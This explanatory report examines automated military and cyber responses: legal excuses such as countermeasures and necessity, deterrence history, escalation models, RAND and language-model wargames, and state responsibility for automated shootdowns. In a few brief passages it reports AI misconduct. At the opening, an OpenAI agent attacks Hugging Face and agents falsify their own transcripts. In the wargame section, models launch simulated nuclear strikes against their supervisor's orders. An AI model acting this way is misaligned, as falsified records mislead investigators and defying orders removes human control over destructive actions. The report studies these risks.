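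The date of 20 July comes only from OpenAI's report, which METR did not set out to verify. METR did find small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts it examined. Investigators who rely on an AI system's own record of its actions may therefore need to check that record against others that the system can't alter.

Even a correct trace to OpenAI would not have justified retaliation against a state. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) suggests that the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. In that case, investigators could have traced every step to a computer in China and still not known whether the Chinese government was involved.

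### Countermeasures and necessity

The law treats the state responsible for a cyberattack differently from the state where the server used in the attack is located. Suppose hackers working for state R use a server in state B to shut down the power grid of state A. If A breaks into the server and disables it, A may violate B's sovereignty. States disagree about this. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such intrusions, while France takes a stricter view. If A's action would otherwise be unlawful, A needs a legal excuse.

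One possible excuse is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes because another state has broken the law. The usual statement of the rules is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these articles, A may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, to make it stop or repair the damage. They can't involve force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible as far as possible. A must also call on R to stop and, except in urgent cases, announce its decision and offer to negotiate.

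A's complaint against R therefore does not excuse what A does to B. B might share some responsibility if it knew about the hackers and refused to act, but states disagree about how much the law requires B to do. A state is usually responsible for hackers on its territory only if they are part of its government, if they act under its instructions or control, or if it later endorses their actions. If A blames the wrong state, it can be legally responsible for its countermeasure even if it acted in good faith.

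States also disagree about whether one that has not been attacked may take countermeasures to help an ally that has. Estonia has argued that it may, and France that it may not. If NATO members offered cyber operations for an automatic response, some might have to drop out unless they had been attacked themselves.

Necessity is a different excuse, which does not require a state to have broken the law. A may invoke it against B if disabling the server is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. This could apply if the server were about to shut down A's power grid and nobody could reach its owner, even if A did not know who was behind the attack. Necessity therefore fits the case of a hacked server much better than countermeasures do. But it would not excuse retaliation, because punishing somebody is not the only way to remove the danger.

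These conditions are hard to check automatically. A can decide in advance that its power grid is an essential interest, but software would still have to establish that no alternative would work, such as blocking the traffic, asking the owner to shut the server down, or calling B's government over an incident hotline. It would also have to establish what the server does for other people, because A can't rely on necessity if its action would seriously harm an essential interest of B, such as emergency care at a hospital. Nor can A rely on necessity if it helped to cause the danger. A strike on the Modal customer's container in July would probably not have met the conditions even during the attack, since a company's datasets are hardly an essential interest of a state and Modal could have shut the container down itself.

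## Do automatic responses deter attacks or widen wars?

Automatic responses can do either, depending mainly on what the response is. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles makes an attack less worthwhile and leaves the defender with less damage to avenge. A system that strikes back by itself may make a threat more believable, but it will also act on a false alarm. If the rival has a similar system, the two may respond to each other with increasing force. There is no clear real-world case of two automated systems escalating a war this way, so most of the evidence comes from Cold War history, surveys and games.

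### Threats that nobody can call off

A state can deter an attack by denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. A ship's automatic gun works by denial. Punishment is harder to make believable, because carrying out the threat may only provoke a worse attack. Between two nuclear-armed states, retaliating could be suicidal, so an attacker may bet that the other side will hold back.

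The American economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1960s, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells two of his examples. In one, two mountaineers are tied together and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump would be hard to believe, since both would die, but the climber making the demand can move closer to the edge, where an accident is more likely. In the other, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to choose between swerving and crashing.

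Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic nuclear launch system comes closer than a leader's other options to removing the ability to back down. If a leader makes a public threat or delegates authority to an officer, a person still makes the final decision and may choose not to launch. A computer does not weigh the consequences unless somebody programs it to.

An automatic response can deter an attack only if the potential attacker knows about it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet government builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack, but the machine deters nobody because the government has not yet announced it.

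The system also has to hold its fire when nobody attacks. Suppose an attack would gain the rival *G* and retaliation would cost it *L*. The system retaliates with probability *p* after a real attack, and fires by mistake with probability *q* during the same crisis if there is no attack. Attacking is worth *G* − *p* × *L* to the rival, and holding back is worth −*q* × *L*, so the rival holds back only if:

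***G* < (*p* − *q*) × *L***

Mistakes weaken deterrence because a rival that holds back may be struck anyway. Suppose a human leader would retaliate after half of attacks and never by mistake, while an automatic system would retaliate after 95 per cent of attacks but has a 5 per cent chance of striking when there has been no attack. The automatic system is the better deterrent, since attacking raises the rival's risk of being struck by 90 percentage points, compared with 50 under the human leader. But it also brings a 5 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake. Even a smaller risk adds up if the system stays switched on, and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake each year comes to about 26 per cent over 30 years.

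Automating retaliation works as a deterrent only if the other state can still back down. If two states both automate, neither can back down, yet each has a reason to automate first because the other would then have to back down or face retaliation.

### What the Soviet Union built

The nearest real example is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s better known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter left the last decision to a person, although legend made it a computer that could launch the Soviet arsenal by itself. Once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found that its communications link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

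Perimeter therefore automated the delegation of authority but not the launch. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and designers, and Russia has not published the design, so claims about how it works today are hard to check.

The Soviet government kept the system secret, and Americans read about it in the press only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It therefore could not have deterred an attack by publicly committing the Soviet Union to retaliate. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Some of the people who worked on it later said that this guarantee was also meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful alarm if they knew they would still be able to respond.

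On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report the warning up the chain of command. A system that launched automatically on such a warning might have started a nuclear war. A system with Perimeter's trigger would not have launched, because no bomb had exploded and the leadership was still in contact. The choice of what evidence a system requires before launching can therefore prevent a mistaken launch as effectively as a cautious officer can.

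Biased evidence can mislead people even when no weapon is automatic. The Soviets used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz report that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces moved to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

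### American pre-delegation and Canada

The United States gave similar authority to people. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority to commanders in various circumstances. Eisenhower began with air defence in April 1956, when he approved the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft without a further presidential decision, because bombers might arrive before anyone could reach him. He approved a wider authorisation in 1957, and commanders received detailed instructions for it in 1959.

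One of the air-defence weapons was the Genie, an unguided nuclear rocket that a fighter would fire at a group of bombers. The shortest route for Soviet bombers crossed the Arctic and Canada, so many of these weapons would have exploded over Canadian territory. From 1957, Canada let American fighters armed with the rockets enter its airspace in an air-defence emergency. The two countries also placed their air defences under a joint command, NORAD. Canada's forces began to receive American nuclear warheads at the end of 1963. The United States kept custody of them, and both governments had to authorise their use.

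Canada shared a joint command, NORAD, with the United States, but its response to a US alert was not automatic. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States raised its forces' alert level on 22 October 1962 and expected the Canadian part of NORAD to follow. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker withheld formal approval until 24 October, although his defence minister, Douglas Harkness, had quietly ordered most of the preparations. The delay kept a political check in place for two days, but Soviet observers might have seen Canadian forces preparing and assumed that the government had agreed.

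The American instructions also stayed secret for decades, so they did little as a public threat. Their main value was to ensure a response if an attack destroyed Washington. Delegating to officers risks one of them acting alone, but an officer can also doubt an alarm, as Petrov did.

### Do people believe an automatic threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's logic by asking British citizens and Members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Some citizens then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, with humans deciding whether to launch. Other citizens read that an AI system would launch automatically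 if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The MPs read both versions in random order.

The researchers stressed to the first group that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left that sentence out for the second group and the MPs, which made any difference between the two threats harder to detect.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
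|---|---|---|---|
| Did nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Were people less willing to cross the line? | Yes: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 11% | Not significantly | Yes: support fell by about 9 points |
| Did an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

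The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, at just under 40 per cent, yet they were more willing to back down from the automatic one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automatic threat, because nobody can reason with a computer. The MPs may also have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to an unprecedented machine.

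Explicit threats had a large effect whether or not they were automated. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made people see it as more dangerous and want more military spending. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects.

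These results give only limited support to the case for automatic retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects meaningful but modest and advise NATO countries against building such systems. All participants in the experiment were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, which removed a major obstacle. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, since it would be unlikely to show a rival the source code, and the rival might suspect a bluff. The threat in the scenario also protects an invasion, so if automation makes threats more credible, an aggressor can use it to keep defenders away.

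A rival may also try to disable the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automatic deterrent might therefore make an attack more likely if a rival believes it can hack the system.

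### How restrained replies can add up

Two sides can escalate even if each intends to use less force than it has suffered. In an illustrative model with invented numbers, State A and its rival R each reply with 0.9 times the force they think the other has used, but each overestimates that force by 30 per cent. Every reply is therefore 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times the last action, and one reply from each side multiplies the force by about 1.37. If A's system mistakenly fires with a force of 10 units, R replies with 11.7 units and A then responds with about 13.7.

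| Reply | Who replies | Force actually received | Force it thinks it received | Force it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10.0 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 2 | A | 11.7 | 15.2 | 13.7 |
| 3 | R | 13.7 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| 4 | A | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.7 |
| 10 | A | 41.1 | 53.4 | 48.1 |

Each side can see from its own records that it always used less force than it believed it had received, yet the exchange still grows almost fivefold in ten replies. To shrink it, both sides would have to answer with less than about 0.77 times the force they perceive, because 0.77 × 1.3 is roughly 1.

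The speed of the replies determines whether anyone can step in, though it does not change the multiplier. The two governments have ten days to discover the original mistake if each reply takes a day, but less than two minutes if each takes ten seconds. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of such "flash wars", a term that recalls the sudden crashes of automated markets.

Overestimates may be larger when a machine causes the first incident. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, law professor Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. A rival may accept an apology for a frightened pilot's mistake, but suspect that a machine did what its owners designed it to do.

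An ally can make matters worse by responding separately. Suppose A's ally B also has an automatic system, which answers R at 0.3 times the force it perceives, with the same 30 per cent overestimate. R treats the two replies as one action by the alliance. Together, the allies answer at 1.2 times the force they perceive, although neither exceeds 0.9 alone, and each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.83. After five exchanges, the force is about 20 times its starting level, compared with less than five times without B.

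Better sensors alone would not solve this. If everyone measured the other side's force perfectly, an exchange between only A and R would die down, but B's extra reply would still make it grow by 8 per cent each time. The two allies need a limit on their combined response. If the overestimates remain and R keeps to its rule, that limit would have to be about 0.66 times the force they perceive. Separate ceilings for each national system would be enough only if they added up to less than this.

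Real allies have sometimes prevented escalation by restraining each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute the absence of a direct great-power war during the Cold War partly to decision times of several hours, direct communication, and enough distance between great powers and the smaller forces they backed. A great power could restrain those forces or deny responsibility for them. Kempkey and colleagues argue that autonomous systems could reduce this decision time and distance. Their estimate that alliances and proxy wars are "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of a great-power war is a qualitative judgment.

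The model leaves out much of what stops wars, including fear, ammunition shortages and leaders who decide to accept a loss. It also leaves out political pressure to keep fighting. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which drone fleets respond automatically to each border crossing, while leaders hesitate to stop them for fear of looking weak. Fear of looking weak could also keep a real government from switching off such a system during a crisis.

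### People and machines in RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a wargame set in a future East Asia full of AI-equipped forces. China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, describes the sequence of events.

The United States and Japan held an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. The Chinese side only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

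Up to that point nobody had died. The American and Japanese side then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew out of range after suffering damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

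RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account suggests two further causes. The American players could not tell what an AI-directed blockade was meant to achieve, and the Chinese side may have thought that destroying uncrewed machines carried little risk. The allies' automatic missile defences did not start the fighting, and the first deaths followed a decision by people.

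According to the foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines suffer the losses, which was roughly how the allies operated. It considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' caution left them reacting to China's moves. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A crew's presence shows that a government is willing to risk lives, but it also makes retaliation more likely if crew members die.

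Players in a RAND wargame signalled resolve by changing how much control they gave their autonomous systems. RAND warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. If one side's system mistakes a withdrawal for a move to a better firing position, its response could punish the rival for backing down.

One game cannot show how often any of this would happen, and the foundation accepts that the outcome depends on who plays. A 2024 tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution also explored incidents between uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that the game led the center to call for the United States to lead on rules that would keep collisions from escalating.

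### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since used large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to play governments in experiments. The models choose national actions rather than aim weapons, so the results mainly concern AI that advises leaders or makes strategic decisions for them.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers started with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at first, and none had reduced the overall tension by the end. Violent and nuclear actions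 were much rarer than peaceful ones. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained with human feedback.

Those models are now old, but newer ones had similar problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises tests by Xu and colleagues in 2025 on 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. This strengthens the case for keeping a check on the launcher that is separate from the model.

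Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could make a model less aggressive without retraining it. With a small model, Mistral-7B, they either changed the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions of about 1,800 words. They ran the neutral scenario ten times for each setting. The score averages the severity of each country's actions, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

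| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to balance its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model took roughly six nuclear actions across all ten runs. When Elbaum and Panter asked it to think about de-escalation, it took none. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

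If a few dozen words in a model's instructions can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or hostile change to those instructions might raise it just as easily. Telling the model about the causes of escalation had much less effect than asking it to consider a peaceful option. Even with the best settings, tension rose over the 14 days. The study covered only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the model could have scored low on escalation by giving in to every demand.

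In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models more room to bargain. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

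No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Conflict also sped up when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats. Credibility helped neither side because neither would back down, as in Schelling's game of chicken when both drivers have already thrown out their steering wheels.

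Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A commander who tested a model only without deadlines could therefore misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. However, the number of games was small, and the deadlines applied to events in the story, not to the models' actual response time.

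Comparisons with people suggest that simulated leaders are a poor substitute for real ones. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the game, an AI-enabled weapon set to fire automatically causes Chinese casualties by mistake, and the players have to decide what to do next. According to Payne's summary of this research, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

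### How far the games carry over

War games could exaggerate escalation for several reasons. Players know that nobody will die, and designers choose scenarios that are likely to produce a conflict because an uneventful game would teach them little. In Payne's simulations every game ended with a winner, so models may have treated the crisis as a contest even when a cautious government would have settled for a draw. Games could also understate escalation, because they lack some of the pressures of real crises, such as exhausted officials and public anger over real deaths.

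Nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, so language models also have no data from which to learn how to fight such a war, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out. They can draw only on histories, theories and novels about what might happen. Researchers writing in War on the Rocks want to calibrate AI players and run controlled games many times, so that the results are more than anecdotes. A useful test would be to give human experts and models the same crisis, change one condition, such as whether an ally responds separately, and compare how much each group escalates.

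The most important objection for air defence is that a ship's gun cannot make strategic choices, such as threatening a city, bluffing or invading. It has a short list of targets and a single response. The experiments with language models therefore provide little reason to stop using automatic guns against missiles. The automatic defences in RAND's game also did not provoke China.

Narrow defensive fire can still start a wider conflict if it hits the wrong target. If the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 had belonged to a rival, the rival might have treated the deaths as an attack. A government that automates only its defence therefore still needs a quick way to tell a rival about such a mistake. It also has to keep retaliation out of the automatic system, so that if the rival strikes back, it does not trigger an automatic counterstrike.

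### When interception gives leaders time

A reliable defence can reduce the pressure to retaliate, because leaders have less damage to answer for. In the illustrative model, if A responds only to the damage from what gets through, stopping 27 per cent or more of R's force in each attack makes the exchange shrink instead of grow. If A stops 90 per cent, a force of 10 units does one unit of damage, and A's next reply is 1.17 units. If A instead responds to what R tried to do, interception still saves lives but does not slow the escalation.

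Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 fit the argument. On the night of 13 April, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles. Israeli forces, with American, British and Jordanian help, stopped nearly all of them (99 per cent, according to Israel's military). President Biden urged Israel to treat the defence as a victory, and Israel replied six days later with a small strike near Isfahan. When Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October, more of them got through, and Israel replied with a much larger attack. Other things had changed by then, including the war in Lebanon, so the comparison does not prove that interception led to the smaller reply in April. Pilots also shot down many of the drones in April, so the case is evidence for effective defence in general rather than for automated firing in particular.

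The interceptions over Türkiye in March 2026 are weaker evidence, because nobody can know what the allies would have done if a missile had hit a Turkish city. The successful defence at least gave the council time to meet before anyone had to decide whether to retaliate.

However, attackers can overwhelm a defence. A system that stops 90 per cent of missiles lets through one in a raid of ten but ten in a raid of 100, and a larger share gets through once interceptors run out. Leaders who have come to rely on the defence may also react more strongly when it fails.

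A good defence can also alarm a rival. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, lists missile defence among the non-nuclear weapons that make nuclear deterrence more fragile. If a state can shoot down most of the missiles its rival has left after a first strike, it has less to fear from striking first. The rival may respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner. This danger comes mainly from large systems that could stop much of a nuclear attack. A gun that protects one ship from missiles a few kilometres away does not threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, so a government can automate it without giving the rival that reason to fire first.

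## Who answers in law when an automated response goes wrong?

A state is responsible for what its forces' weapons do, whether or not a person approved the shot. If a launcher fires automatically at an airliner, the state operating the launcher is therefore the easiest to hold responsible. Allies who supplied the radar data or set the firing conditions are harder to hold responsible. Convicting an individual is harder still, because the gravest crimes usually require intent and probably nobody meant to hit an airliner. A state may also plead an honest mistake, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether that excuses it.

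### Judging self-defence before the attack

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under customary law, force used in self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than stopping the attack requires. Once states are fighting, international humanitarian law also requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

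An officer under attack can apply those limits to what is happening, but whoever writes a standing rule has to apply them to attacks that have not happened yet. This is fairly easy for a gun that only destroys missiles about to hit its ship, because there is rarely a milder way to stop a missile. It is much harder for a system that fires back at people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) discusses an invented example from a New York Times blog, in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips, his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot reacts to the gunshots. "Return fire when fired upon" would be a lawful rule for most attacks on a patrol, but here nobody is attacking and force isn't necessary. A soldier who saw the man fall might hold fire, but the robot would do so only if its programmers had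 thought of the case.

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) use the term "automated self-defence" for systems that choose and carry out a response to signs of aggression without human intervention. They worry that such a response could start a war, a decision normally made by political leaders. They point out that governments have mostly negotiated about AI used during a war. The political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 refers to humanitarian law. A document that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 goes a little further and mentions the UN Charter.

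A country's own law may also limit which decisions its leaders can hand over to machines. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Deeks argues that autonomous defences against very fast attacks, such as hypersonic missiles, may in effect delegate the decision to start a war. She advises states that want such a system to check first whether their domestic law allows that delegation. In the United States, where the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, she wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*.

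Erskine and Miller also summarise three of Deeks's scenarios, in which a flawed system, a sabotaged system and two competing systems each start a fight by mistake. In the third, underwater drones from two states meet. One state's drones use sonar to study the others, which jam it. The first state's drones are programmed to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. The other state's drones treat the shots as an attack and sink the drones that fired them. A lawyer might have approved most of these rules separately. The weakest rule is to fire warning shots in response to jamming, since jamming is poor evidence of an attack. Both states could also have foreseen that their drones would meet others, and tested for it.

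### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship had the Aegis system, but its captain decided to fire. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed an attack was under way, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether such a mistake excused the United States. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims.

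On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only if there really is an attack, however carefully it checked before responding. The International Court of Justice came close to this view in 2003, when it called the test of necessity "strict and objective" in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) similarly argues that effects matter more in law than intent. It adds that AI strengthens this argument because opaque software can make a state of mind difficult or even impossible to establish.

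The more lenient view, which the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, adopts, excuses a state that acted reasonably and in good faith given what it knew at the time. Some lawyers would limit the excuse to reactions that leave no time to deliberate. That limited excuse could cover a crew with 18 seconds to act, but it fits an automated response badly because, although the machine may have only seconds, the people who wrote its rule probably had months to deliberate.

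Known error rates weaken the excuse further. Suppose a classifier mistakes one passing airliner in a million for a missile, and 500 airliners a day fly within the launcher's range. If the launcher stays in automatic mode for a year, 182,500 flights will pass, and the chance that it fires on at least one of them is about 17 per cent. A government that has seen these figures can hardly call the shootdown a surprise.

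A European human rights case shows how a court can excuse the people who fired and still blame the state. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA because officials had told them that the three could detonate a bomb by remote control. There was no bomb in their car. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The ruling concerned human rights law, not self-defence between states, but under its reasoning judges could examine how an automated response was prepared, including whether engineers had tested the software under realistic conditions, whether anyone had tested its security by trying to hack it, and how commanders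 had planned for false alarms.

A state might instead plead force majeure, which excuses conduct that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examines this defence. A state cannot rely on it if it contributed to the situation or accepted the risk, so an ordinary classification error would rarely qualify. Sabotage that good security could not have prevented would be more likely to qualify. Even if the defence succeeds, the state may owe compensation.

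### One airliner, three states

Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, asks which state is accountable, for what and to whom, when an AI application selects a target and civilians die. Suppose states A, B and C have put forces in B under an alliance's command. After a missile raid, the alliance's commander, an officer from C, lowers the firing threshold from 98 to 90 per cent confidence. The next day, A's radar software labels an airliner from state D a cruise missile with 93 per cent confidence, and B's launcher, set to automatic, shoots it down over B's territory. The launcher would not have fired under the old threshold. Assume that the shot was unlawful and that no court would excuse the mistake.

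Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. B's soldiers switched the launcher to automatic, so the shot is B's act, and B can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. A's forces only supplied a false label, so to hold A responsible, D would have to show that A broke a duty of its own, such as a duty to take precautions, and that the label caused the deaths. C's officer is still a member of C's forces but set the threshold on the alliance's behalf, so C would argue that the order was not its act.

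A state that helps another to break the law is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. A did not know that the object was an airliner, so it would probably not be responsible on this ground. D would have a stronger case if A's engineers had reported dozens of mislabelled airliners and A had kept sending tracks without warning B. Even then, D might fail, because lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the wrongful act. The International Court of Justice required at least knowledge in its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia.

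**Several responsible states.** If more than one state is responsible for the same wrongful act, D may claim against each, though it can't recover more than its total loss. D may not be able to bring them all before a court, however. In 1954 the International Court of Justice refused to decide a dispute over Albanian gold because it would first have had to rule on the responsibility of Albania, which had not agreed to take part. In 1992 it let Nauru sue Australia alone over mined land that Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered together. D could therefore sue B alone if B accepts the court's jurisdiction. A claim that A had assisted B would require the court to find first that B broke the law, so the court would probably refuse to decide it if B had not accepted its jurisdiction.

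**Control by an international organisation.** The commission's 2011 articles make an organisation responsible for the conduct of troops that a state lends it if the organisation has effective control of that conduct. Courts have applied different tests of control. The last column below is an inference from their reasoning.

| Case | What happened | What the court decided | Who might answer for the airliner |
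|---|---|---|---|
| Behrami and Saramati, European Court of Human Rights, 2007 | NATO-led troops in Kosovo detained a man | The UN had "ultimate authority and control", so the detention was its act | The organisation at the top |
| Al-Jedda, same court, 2011 | British troops in Iraq detained a man for more than three years | The UN had neither ultimate nor effective control, so Britain was responsible | B |
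| Nuhanović, Dutch Supreme Court, 2013 | Dutch peacekeepers made men leave their base at Srebrenica | The Netherlands had effective control, and a state and the UN can both be responsible | B, possibly with the alliance |
| Jaloud, European Court of Human Rights, 2014 | A man died in a shooting at a Dutch-run checkpoint in a British-led part of Iraq | The Netherlands had kept full command of its troops | B |

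B could have switched off the launcher at any time, so B would probably be responsible under the later cases. The 2007 approach would make the alliance responsible instead, which would be much worse for the families. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and the alliance could claim immunity in national courts.

Allies can agree on who pays compensation without deciding who was at fault. NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed in one another's countries covers damage to third parties in the host country. If several allies are responsible, they share the compensation equally, and they can do the same if nobody can establish whose forces caused the damage. If that agreement applied here and the families' claims came to 300 million euros, A, B and C would pay 100 million each, even if a court would have blamed only B.

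### What a commander must have known

State responsibility leads to compensation, not prison. To convict someone of deliberately attacking civilians, a prosecutor has to prove that the person meant to attack them, but the soldiers who set B's launcher to automatic mode expected it to fire at missiles.

Command responsibility lets courts convict superiors for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's crime, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, as it covers military commanders who "should have known". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that commanders have no general duty to look for such information, while judges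 at the International Criminal Court have read its statute as requiring commanders to seek it more actively. Courts also differ on how much to expect of a distant commander. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

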